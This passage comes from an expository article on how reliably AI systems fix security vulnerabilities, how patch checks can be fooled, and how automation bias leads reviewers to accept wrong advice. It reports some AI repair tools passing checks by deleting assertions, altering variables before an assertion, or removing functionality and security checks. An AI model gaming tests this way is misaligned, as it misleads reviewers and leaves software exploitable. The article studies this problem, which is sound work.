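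**Tools and information** also matter. Al-Maamari gave the model the Java code and the name of the type of weakness, and asked for corrected code. The model could not compile code or run tests, and 13.2% of its patches failed to compile, a mistake that an agent with a compiler would usually notice and correct. By contrast, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested agents on 63 crashes from a US government competition and gave each agent the whole repository, an input that triggered the crash and the crash log. The security half of Al-Maamari's score depends on passing or failing an exploit test, which leaves little room for a near miss. The near-absence of almost-successful patches therefore doesn't support Al-Maamari's conclusion that further prompting would be unlikely to help.

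Some flaws are much harder to fix than others, even within one study. In the Java tests, the model fixed 45% of infinite loops, 40% of a type of flaw in XML processing and 17% of cross-site scripting flaws, but none of the input-validation flaws. Understanding an infinite loop is often enough to fix it, but to validate input the model has to know what the application should accept, which may not be clear from the code. The model also tended to do worse on flaws that humans had fixed with larger patches. Wei and colleagues likewise found that most successes came from relatively simple patches. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that automation handles SQL injection easily, but that cross-site scripting may be exploitable in several ways and need a person or more context.

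Different definitions of success are probably the main reason for the gap between GPT-5.5's results in 2026. A benchmark that runs a fixed set of tests counts plausible fixes. The 1Password researchers had their graders look for any remaining exploit path and any unwanted change in behaviour, which is closer to counting correct fixes. The definition can change the result even for a single set of patches. CyberScoop reported the 1Password success rate as 47%, apparently because it counted fixes that changed other behaviour as successes.

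A study that ran only one kind of test would make the fixes look even better. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* reports that an average of 72.3% of patches could pass either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. In the Java study, 10.3% of all patches, and 35% of those for permission flaws, passed every functional test but remained exploitable. These patches would worry a security team more than the study's headline failure rate, because a team without an exploit test would have merged them.

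Strict tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Al-Maamari found that 51.4% of patches failed on both security and function, but three-quarters of all patches passed at least 96.8% of the tests that the human fix passed, so most of the patches in the failing group must have broken only a few tests. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) compared five models and found that five of the security tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the expected one. Correcting those tests raised every model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

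### Security holes in ordinary bug fixes

Most bugs are unrelated to security, but a patch for one can still introduce a vulnerability. In the latest version of their study, from November 2026, Sajadi and colleagues measured how often this happens on SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues from Python projects and the developers' fixes. They ran three static-analysis tools before and after each patch and kept only files in which at least two tools reported something new. One of the researchers then checked each finding by hand.

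| Source of the patches | Issues | Confirmed new vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | About 21,300 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | About 21,300 | 12 | 12 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, introduced about 11 times as many vulnerabilities as the developers did. In one case, it was given an issue about strengthening password hashing. The project already used Argon2, an algorithm designed to make guessing passwords slow, but the model wrote a new hasher around SHA-256, which lacks that protection. Someone who accepted the patch would have believed they were improving security.

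The absolute rate was low, with 131 issues affected, or 0.6% of the total, compared with 0.06% for developers. The tools detect only certain patterns, so both true rates are probably higher.

On the smaller set, most of the systems had vulnerability counts close to the developers', and counts of two, three and four are too small to rank them. OpenHands had far more, at 44, but 35 of them came from three issues, and its patch for one of those issues ran to more than 500,000 lines, too long for a reviewer to read. The agents solved only 22% to 34% of the issues, and the count includes unsuccessful patches. Some of these vulnerabilities were therefore in patches that developers would have rejected because they plainly didn't work.

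The results are also a poor guide to current tools. Llama 3.3 is an old model, GPT-5.4 nano is a small one, and OpenHands was running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The evidence about which patches are riskier may stay relevant for longer. Llama's vulnerable patches changed an average of 1.72 files, compared with 1.25 for all its patches. They also came more often from issues without a code example, though that link was very weak.

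### How often do people get fixes wrong?

Professional developers also ship incomplete security fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Li and Paxson in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 54% in the 1Password study, because the human fixes had already been through whatever testing and review their projects required, while the AI patches were raw output on problems chosen for their difficulty. A fair comparison would need developers' first drafts for the same vulnerabilities, written with the same information.

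None of the patching benchmarks has such a comparison. The 1Password researchers treated the official patches as the standard. Al-Maamari confirmed that all 64 human patches compile and pass every test, but the benchmark depends on those patches working, so its design guarantees the human score of 100%.

The study closest to a direct contest is much older and used beginners. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015), that year's best-known study of overfitting fixes, used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming class. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor from the assignment and the other mostly generated by an automatic tool from a model solution. The researchers let repair tools, including GenProg, use one set and then ran the patched programs on the other.

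When the tools used the instructor's tests as a guide, the median patch passed all of those tests but only 75% of the unseen ones. Fuller test suites led to better patches. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break working behaviour than to repair anything. This is a concern for mature software, which usually passes nearly all of its tests.

One student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers. It passed six of the instructor's seven tests and five of the six generated ones. Using the generated tests, GenProg removed one condition and added this:

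```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The program now passed all six generated tests but only five of the instructor's seven. Given 6, 2 and 8, it returned 8 instead of 6. None of the generated tests covered that ordering.

The students had faced much the same task. They could submit their work repeatedly and see how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final versions overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between their patches and the tools'. This suggests that people also tune code until the tests pass. However, the students were novices writing programs of about 20 lines, so the result is weak evidence of how an experienced engineer who knows the codebase would perform.

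### Failure rates in production

Results from working systems look far better than those from the tests. OpenAI runs a pipeline called the Defense Factory that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, and Lbath and colleagues report that only 0.53% of its fixes were rolled back. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that the pipeline tests patches before sending them to a reviewer with the evidence, and independently retests fixes after deployment. The low figure therefore reflects models, tests and people working together, and suggests that this combination can filter out most patches that cause visible problems.

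The rollback rate does not show that 99.47% of the fixes were correct, because teams roll back a change when they notice that it has broken something, and an incomplete fix usually breaks nothing. The Spring AI patches that only escaped a few characters could have stayed in place indefinitely. Retesting would catch some incomplete fixes, depending on how far the new tests go beyond the original exploit.

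Merge rates also don't measure whether fixes are correct. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a programme that sends AI-assisted fixes to open-source projects. Mierczuk and colleagues used two of the programme's patches as a case study in the limitations of AI patching.

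## What can automated checks prove about a fix?

The evidence that often comes with a suggested fix, such as a closed alert or a passing test run, is weaker than it looks. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, studied AI-written patches that had blocked a known exploit and passed the project's existing tests. Of these patches, 42% failed the tests that developers had written for their own fixes. A wrong fix can also pass any of the stronger checks, and a check loses much of its value once the tool has used it to choose the fix. The checks below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

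### Rerunning the scanner

A closed alert shows only that the scanner no longer finds the pattern it looks for. In the customer search, a patch could hide the path from the visitor's text to the query and leave the query as vulnerable as before:

```python
session["name"] = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + session["name"] + "'"
```

If a patch passes the name through the session store, a scanner that doesn't follow data there would lose track of the name and close the alert. A developer is unlikely to write such a patch as a security fix, but a tool that rescans its own patches might.

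### A proof-of-concept test

A proof-of-concept test runs a known exploit against the patched program. A pass shows that this attack no longer works, which is better evidence than a closed alert because the test runs the program. A variation of the attack may still succeed, as one did against the `ATTACH DATABASE` filter.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, give an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that extracts archives. An archive could contain an entry named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the intended directory. In 2016 the project added a check that, in simplified form, looked like this:

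```java
if (!file.getAbsolutePath().startsWith(dir.getAbsolutePath()))
    throw new IOException("outside the target directory");
```

This blocks `../escape.txt`, but `startsWith` compares characters, not directories. If the files belong in `/tmp/x/target`, an entry that lands in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` passes the check because its path starts with the same characters. The project closed this gap more than nine years later by adding a path separator to the comparison, and a test based on `../escape.txt` would have passed the whole time.

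People wrote that patch, but AI agents make similar mistakes. Iranmanesh and colleagues had one agent patch 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs while another attacked the patches. In 41 runs, the attacker found a new, working exploit for a patch that had blocked the original exploit. Some of these may have been close variants of the original, since no automatic check confirmed that they took a different route.

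A test can also seem to pass because it never ran properly. P2PATCH therefore records each exploit as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and a timeout or failed build counts as inconclusive. If the only verdicts were reproduced and blocked, a patch that broke the test's build could look secure.

### The existing test suite

Passing the project's own tests shows only that the patch preserves the behaviour those tests check, and a test may run a line of code without checking its result.

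PHP has about 18,700 tests, and Yu and colleagues found a bad patch that passed them. The language's `range()` function lists the numbers or characters between two endpoints. To decide whether both endpoints were strings, it added together the numeric codes for their types, but some mixed pairs gave the same total as two strings. PHP then tried to read a number as text and crashed. The developers and an AI repair tool fixed this differently (again simplified):

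```c
// Developers: treat a mixed pair as numbers
if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
    goto handle_numeric_inputs;

// Repair tool: refuse anything that isn't a string
if (Z_TYPE_P(user_start) != IS_STRING)
    /* raise an error */
```

Both patches stop the crash. But `range(9.9, '0')` is a valid call that should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, and the tool's patch makes it raise an error. No existing test covered this call.

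Even the claim that a patch passed the tests can be false. GenProg's developers reported that this early repair tool had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure. Only 110 produced the right output on every test, and only 5, covering two defects, were correct.

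Many of the tests did not check the program's output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. For PHP, GenProg used the patched copy of PHP to run the script that judged the patch, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, often in a feature that only the failing test exercised. Some patches removed security checks, and one reopened a libtiff vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it correctly fixed three defects to GenProg's two. (The benchmark was partly unfair to all these tools, since 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to the software and not bugs.)

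They also corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg. After two rounds, GenProg produced no patches, so the better tests had stopped the wrong fixes without helping the tool find correct ones.

Faulty test software still distorts results. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, reports that correcting the program that reads test logs changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of SWE-bench.

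### Tests withheld from the fixer

When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test of how the program should now behave. A repair tool working on the unpatched program doesn't have that test, so the test is a good independent check of the tool's fix. For example, the test for `range()` lists the ten numbers the call should return.

Yu and colleagues collected such tests for 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three AI repair systems, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, and gave every combination five attempts at each vulnerability. Of the resulting patches, 2,952 blocked the exploit and passed the existing test suite, but 1,250 of those (42.3%) failed the developers' tests. The failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% across the six combinations, so the problem was not limited to one tool.

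For 28% of the vulnerabilities, the systems produced patches that passed the original checks, but all of these patches failed the developers' test. More attempts of the same kind would probably have produced more patches that passed the original checks, but no correct ones.

About 54% of the rejected patches broke the program's specified behaviour, as the `range()` patch did. Another 41% changed a different function from the one the developers had changed, often suppressing a crash where it appeared without fixing its cause. The rest were rejected for poor coding practice.

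The 42.3% may include some correct patches, because a developer's test can be too strict. One of the tests for the Python interpreter requires a particular type of exception, so a patch that safely raised another type would fail. The figure also leaves out bad patches that passed the tests. When Yu and colleagues compared the 1,702 passing patches with the developers' fixes, they judged that 172 had got around a check without repairing the fault. Some had deleted an assertion, a line that halts the program when a condition is false, or changed a variable just before it so that the assertion would hold. Without those 172, about 52% of the originally accepted patches remain. Newer models may do better, but the exploit and the old test suite would be no better at catching their mistakes.

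### Comparison with a reference fix

Researchers can also run a patch and the developers' fix on many generated inputs and look for differences. If there are none, the two behave alike on those inputs.

Wu and colleagues describe an audit by Wang, Pradel and Liu of 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Running all the available developer tests exposed 68 wrong patches. Comparing the patches with the reference flagged 260, but only 45 patches were in both groups, so neither check can replace the other.

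A difference also doesn't always mean the patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct, which is usually a sign that nobody had specified what the program should do.

Comparing a patch with the official fix won't reveal a flaw that both share. A copy of the 2016 plexus-utils fix would have passed this check, even though that fix left a gap. Flawed official fixes may not be rare, since Iranmanesh and colleagues found attacks that still worked after the official fix for 40 of their 101 vulnerabilities. The projects later closed 14 of these gaps themselves. A newly discovered vulnerability has no official fix to compare against, so the check is mainly useful for research.

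### Formal proof

A formal proof can show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, including inputs nobody tested. Qi and colleagues noted in 2015 that repair tools can guarantee a correct patch when a specification is available. One such tool worked on programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers write what each function must do into the code.

The guarantee covers only what the specification contains. Suppose that the specification for the customer search requires that a visitor's text never become part of an SQL command. This function satisfies it:

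```python
def search(name):
    return []
```

To rule this out, the specification must also require the search to return every matching customer, and it must define a match. Few projects have such a specification, and whoever writes one can misunderstand the requirements, just as whoever writes a patch can.

### When the fixer has already seen the check

A passed check is evidence for a fix only if a wrong fix might have failed it. If a tool keeps writing patches until one passes the test suite, every patch it delivers will have passed, so a reviewer can't use the result to tell correct patches from incorrect ones. The suite still eliminates worse attempts, but the reviewer needs some other check to learn whether the delivered patch is correct.

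Hiding the tests from the tool doesn't fully solve this because, as Wu and colleagues point out, repeated pass or fail verdicts can still guide its search.

A tool that writes its own tests can also repeat its misunderstanding in them. The bad `range()` patch treats a mixed pair of endpoints as an error. A test based on the same misunderstanding would check that `range(9.9, '0')` raises an error, and the patch would pass. The reviewer would then see a passing test even though both the fix and the test are wrong about PHP. Having a different model write the test is only a partial safeguard, since the two models may have learned from similar data and interpret the request the same way.

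In an experiment reported by Wu and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues measured how far generated tests can mislead. Two models attempted 449 programming tasks, then revised their patches using the generated tests. The researchers ran withheld tests on every patch that passed the generated ones.

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of those, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First attempt | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
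| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First attempt | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision gave each model 22 more passing patches, but 14 of Claude's additional patches and 13 of GPT-4o's were wrong, leaving gains of only 8 and 9 correct patches. Revision was useful, but a patch that passed only after revision was much less likely to be correct than one that passed on the first attempt.

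P2PATCH is designed to avoid this by creating new checks as it runs. Its attacking agent can't edit the program and its patching agent can't edit the exploits, while ordinary software runs each exploit and records the result. The final patch must block every exploit that got past an earlier one. Iranmanesh and colleagues scored the final patches on a separate set of exploits that neither agent had seen. On average, P2PATCH blocked 84.7% of them, compared with 78.1% for an agent that patched once without an exploit to work from. The mean cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is still cheap. About 15% of the withheld attacks still got through on average, counting three vulnerabilities for which P2PATCH delivered no acceptable patch. These results come from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might let fewer attacks through.

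### What it costs to filter out bad patches

Repair researchers have also built filters meant to discard overfitting fixes before anyone reviews them. A filter can let a wrong patch through (false acceptance) or throw away a correct one (false rejection).

Wu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with figures from *Enhancing APR with PRISM* (Song and Oh, 2025). For a standard collection of Java bugs, ten repair tools had generated 1,937 patches that passed the existing tests, of which 589 were correct and 1,348 were wrong. In 176 cases, a tool's first patch for a bug was correct. (A bug counts more than once if several tools fixed it.) Song and Oh then applied their own filter, PRISM, and several older ones. The last column below shows the share of all patches that each filter classified correctly, calculated from Song and Oh's counts.

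| Filter | Correct first choices | Correct patches discarded | Wrong patches discarded | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 0 | 0 | |
| PATCH-SIM | 127 | 197 (33%) | 223 (17%) | 32% |
| ODS | 58 | 429 (73%) | 1,071 (79%) | 64% |
| PRISM | 185 | 7 (1%) | 329 (24%) | 47% |

PRISM raised the number of correct first choices because removing a wrong patch from the top of a list can move a correct one up. PATCH-SIM also promoted some correct patches this way, but it lost far more than it promoted. It discarded a larger share of the correct patches than of the wrong ones.

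ODS classified the most patches correctly but harmed repair the most. A useless filter could still score well on accuracy because about 70% of the patches were wrong. A filter that rejected every patch would be right about 70% of the time and fix nothing.

PATCH-SIM's trouble comes from an assumption that a good patch barely changes what happens in tests that already passed. Song and Oh give an example in which this is false. Here are two one-character patches, each of which changes `!=` to `==`:

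```java
if (dataset == null) return result;          // correct
if (masd == null) result = masd.getMean();   // wrong
```

The first patch makes the function stop early only when there is no data. PATCH-SIM rejects it because it changes the path that passing tests take through the program. Yet it was the only correct patch that one of the tools found for that bug. The second patch calls a method on a missing object, which causes a crash. PRISM can tell the two apart because it analyses how each patch changes the program's behaviour, including whether it adds or removes this kind of crash. PRISM was also trained to keep at least 90% of the correct patches in its training data.

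Song and Oh were testing their own product. Older filters often score worse on new patches. In its original evaluation, PATCH-SIM kept all 29 correct patches from repair tools and discarded 62 of 110 wrong ones. Wu and colleagues treat this kind of drop in performance as a reason to retest a filter before using it on patches from a new source.

PRISM may also not be the right choice for security, because it let 1,019 wrong patches through. Accepting a wrong fix may leave a vulnerability open with its alert closed. If the tool rejects a correct fix but can still flag the problem, a developer has to write the fix. A security team might reasonably choose a stricter filter than someone who wants to repair as many ordinary bugs as possible.

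### Overfitting detectors against random choice

Developers of these filters often test them on collections that contain more correct patches than a repair tool would normally produce. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) used more realistic sets. The main one had 819 patches from ten older repair tools, and only 129 of those patches were correct. They asked whether a filter would help a developer find a correct patch sooner than picking at random.

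If a bug has N patches and K of them are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch in n random picks is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One bug had four correct patches and six wrong ones. Four picks give a 93% chance of success and five give 98%, so a developer needs five picks to be at least 95% sure. The best detector for this bug removed every wrong patch and needed only one inspection. Two others needed seven, and one discarded all the correct patches.

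Random picking matched or beat each of the five detectors on 71% to 96% of the 45 bugs, but the comparison somewhat favours random picking. For 16 of the bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could have won. On the other 29, the range is 55% to 93%. The study also assumes that a developer using a detector reviews every wrong patch it kept before reaching a correct one, whereas random picking has to succeed only 95% of the time. Even allowing for this, the detectors offered little practical help. The median number of patches to inspect was three with most of them, the same as with random picking.

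The detectors also failed in different ways. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, caught 87% of the wrong patches but kept only 45% of the correct ones. Invalidator, which runs the patched program, kept 92% of the correct patches but missed 65% of the wrong ones. It took about three minutes per patch. Combining the two might help, but Williams and colleagues didn't test that. On 170 patches from a newer repair tool based on a language model, no detector was significantly better than chance on the study's most balanced measure. LLM4PatchCorrect runs on an old and fairly small model, so these results don't show how well a current frontier model would judge patches.

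A sixth detector, MIPI, was not in the main comparison because it crashed on 425 of the 819 patches. It looks for patches that make a method's behaviour inconsistent with its name. *Identifying incorrect patches in program repair based on meaning*, the paper that introduced MIPI, reported that it removed 32% of wrong patches and kept 93% of correct ones.

A tool can also avoid false rejection by discarding nothing. *Test based Patch Clustering for Automatically Generated Patches Assessment* describes XTestCluster, which runs newly generated tests on all the patches for a bug, groups the patches by their results, and shows reviewers the inputs on which they behave differently. For the `range()` bug, a reviewer might see that one patch returns ten numbers and another raises an error. Someone familiar with PHP would know which result was right, though the software could not determine it.

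## Does a recommended action mislead people more than a warning?

Automated checks let many wrong fixes through, so the last safeguard is often a person deciding whether to accept one. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision since the 1990s, mostly with pilots and people running simulated industrial systems. They call acting on wrong automated advice a commission error and attribute it to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of weighing all the available evidence. Their experiments show that wrong advice misleads many who receive it, but there is much less evidence that a wrong recommendation misleads more people than a wrong diagnosis.

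### Three routes to a commission error

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. The researchers explained that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. Six of the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges or map. The students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these six, and only one student followed none.

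The students underestimated how often the aid's instructions were correct, guessing 82% on average when the actual figure was 94%. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, students who had it responded correctly to 83 on average, compared with 72 for students who didn't. The experiment can't show whether the recommendation did more harm than a warning would have, because each message contained both.

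People can make such an error by never looking at the gauge, or by looking, seeing that it disagrees, and siding with the aid anyway, which researchers call discounting. To find out which was more common, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which, after a loud bang, an airliner's computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. They usually followed the more reliable source, and they showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. There was also no overall preference in a similar scenario about a car.

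Skitka concluded that commission errors come from failing to check for conflicting evidence, not from discounting it. But the students in the scenarios read a page that spelled out the contradiction, so they couldn't overlook it, and they weren't flying an aircraft at the same time. The scenarios show that people can weigh conflicting evidence sensibly when it is given to them, but not what people do when they are busy.

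Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found evidence of a third route, in which people look at the contrary evidence without taking it in. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, and order the matching repair from a menu. An automated aid offered a diagnosis. The tank levels, flow rates and graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the computer recorded what each student checked.

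In the paper's second experiment, 88 students used an aid that would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it, and the researchers asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

| What the student had done | Students |
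|---|---|
| Had not checked everything needed to expose the error | 6 |
| Had checked everything, but could not correctly recall what it showed | 4 |
| Had checked everything and knew that it contradicted the aid | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble remembering, so ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation. But these numbers are very small, and recall is an indirect measure of attention. A student who noticed the low reading but discounted it could also have remembered it a minute later as normal.

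If this interpretation is right, a record of what someone checked is weak evidence that they checked it properly. The log shows that those four students opened every reading they needed. A code-review system that requires reviewers to open each changed file before approving a patch would produce the same kind of record.

### Pilots in icing

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both make a pilot lose control, but they require nearly opposite responses. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, used this problem to compare a diagnosis with a recommendation. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was. Another nine had a command display, which also showed what to do, and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, and the displays were sometimes wrong.

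Both displays helped pilots when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots using either display handled the icing worse than pilots with no display, and those using the command display did worst. Wrong information also did more harm when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Manzey and colleagues attribute the poorer performance mainly to pilots following the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

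This study is the most direct evidence that a recommendation is riskier than a diagnosis. The participants were professionals, the simulator was realistic, and both displays could make the same mistake about the ice. Pilots with the status display still had to work out a response, which may have given them a reason to compare the diagnosis with what they could feel. But nine pilots per group is a small sample, and later research has relied heavily on this study.

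*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) used a simulated military task to compare an aid that supplied information with three that gave different amounts of help with the decision. According to Manzey and colleagues, every aid improved performance when it was accurate, but wrong advice made decisions less accurate than having no aid, especially when the aid gave a great deal of help, such as naming one best decision.

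That detail matters for suggested fixes because most autofix tools show a single patch. When a tool lists several options, users can at least compare them.

### An experiment where recommendations made no difference

Manzey and colleagues expected their first experiment to confirm this pattern. They divided 56 students into four groups of 14. One group managed the life-support system with only the alarm to signal a failure. The other three groups each had a different aid. The first aid gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told all the students with an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. Each aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks, and got one more wrong.

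| What came with the alarm | Students who ordered the wrong repair |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, recommended actions and automatic execution | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The three aids did not differ significantly, but the groups were so small that the study would probably have missed a real difference of 20 or 30 percentage points. The result is therefore weak evidence that the type of aid doesn't matter.

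The much larger gap is between the first row and the rest. All but one of the students found the fault when they had only an alarm. When the aid added a wrong diagnosis, about four in ten made the wrong repair, whether or not it also recommended actions. On these figures, the risk begins when the aid offers a diagnosis, even if it doesn't recommend a fix.

One reason may be that the diagnosis already implied the repair. A student who believed a valve was leaking only had to pick the repair for a leaking valve from the menu. Many real alerts, such as one for SQL injection, leave the user more to decide. A suggested fix then replaces more of the user's thinking than it did in the simulation, so the experiment may understate the effect of suggested fixes.

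The students' checking habits also complicate the result. On average they opened more than 90% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, and 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all of them. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

Automatic execution did change how people checked the diagnoses. Students with that aid took an average of 21 seconds to order the correct repair, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two groups, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. Students could confirm some complex faults only by adjusting the system and watching how it responded, and those with the most automated aid tended to skip that step. They did not do measurably worse on the one wrong diagnosis, but one wrong diagnosis per person is a weak test.

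The aids still prevented more wrong repairs than they caused. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults correctly, while students without one diagnosed 91% correctly, or about 1.6 wrong repairs each. Following the aid's single mistake added an average of 0.43 wrong repairs per student. The aids would compare less well if they failed more often, or if their mistakes were more dangerous than the ones people make unaided.

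An earlier experiment with essentially the same task found that more automation led to *more* checking (Lorenz et al., 2002, *Automated Fault-Management in a Simulated Spaceflight Micro-World*). One aid diagnosed faults and recommended actions, and another also acted by itself unless the person vetoed it. People with the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and performed better when the automation later broke down and they had to take over.

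Manzey and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Participants improved a lot with practice, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The aid with the veto also waited a fixed time before acting, so agreeing quickly could not speed up the repair. In their version, the repair began as soon as the student confirmed it, and students confirmed sooner. How much the machine does may therefore matter less than whether a quick approval saves the person time.

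### The claim of a boundary at action selection

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. It is the main source for the claim that automation's drawbacks begin at the action-selection stage.

The experiments measured performance in too many different ways to average directly, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated. They then ranked the results, counting two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree:

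τ = (C − D) / √(A × B)

C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one did better, and D is the number in which it did worse. A is the number of pairs not tied on automation, and B is the number not tied on performance. A value of +1 means more automation always went with better results, and −1 means it always went with worse ones.

Across 16 experiments, a higher degree of automation (DOA) had an average effect of +.509 on routine performance. Across nine, its average effect on performance after the automation broke down was −.337. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because higher trees fall harder. The trade-off looked far steeper, at +.68 and −.90, in the six experiments that compared automation that analyzes information with automation that selects an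 action.

These figures are less relevant to wrong fixes than they seem. "After the automation broke down" means that people had lost the aid and had to do the task alone. Their performance then is a test of whether they had lost their skills or their grasp of the situation, not whether they would accept bad advice. The analysis used commission errors elsewhere, as one of several signs that people had lost track of what the system was doing. The average correlation between automation and this broader measure of awareness was −.294.

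The striking −.90 also rests on very little. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory. One is the experiment with 56 students, which contributes a value of −.816. When the aids were switched off, the students who had received recommendations took over as well as those who had received only diagnoses. Only the group whose aid had carried out the actions did worse. That makes one tied pair and two pairs in which more automation did worse:

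τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −.816

In this experiment, the damage appeared when the system went from recommending actions to taking them, one stage later than the supposed boundary between warning and recommending. A developer who reviews and merges each patch is on the safer side of that line, but gets less practice at repair when an agent writes, tests and submits the change.

### Does the pattern hold in realistic work?

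In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that such models predict little about complex jobs. Only 4 of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown and found no effect. They suspect that the concept of levels is faulty and that more data won't fix it. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. Several airlines dropped the levels because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't form a single scale.

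The objection is a good one against the general model, but weaker against the narrower claim about recommendations. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, one of the four, professional pilots received wrong advice in a realistic simulator, and wrong commands did more harm than wrong diagnoses. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists the experiment only as showing a benefit for routine performance, because it included no breakdown that forced the pilots to manage alone.

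In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator with varying amounts of automated help. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at handling failures, and their awareness of the situation improved.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms:

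- The automated procedure system never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant, and an aid that is working properly might well help with that.
- The test of awareness asked which readings were important, not what those readings were. A well-trained operator could answer from general knowledge.
- The operators themselves reported feeling further "out of the loop" as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
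- Each ordering of the conditions had eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine work and failures.

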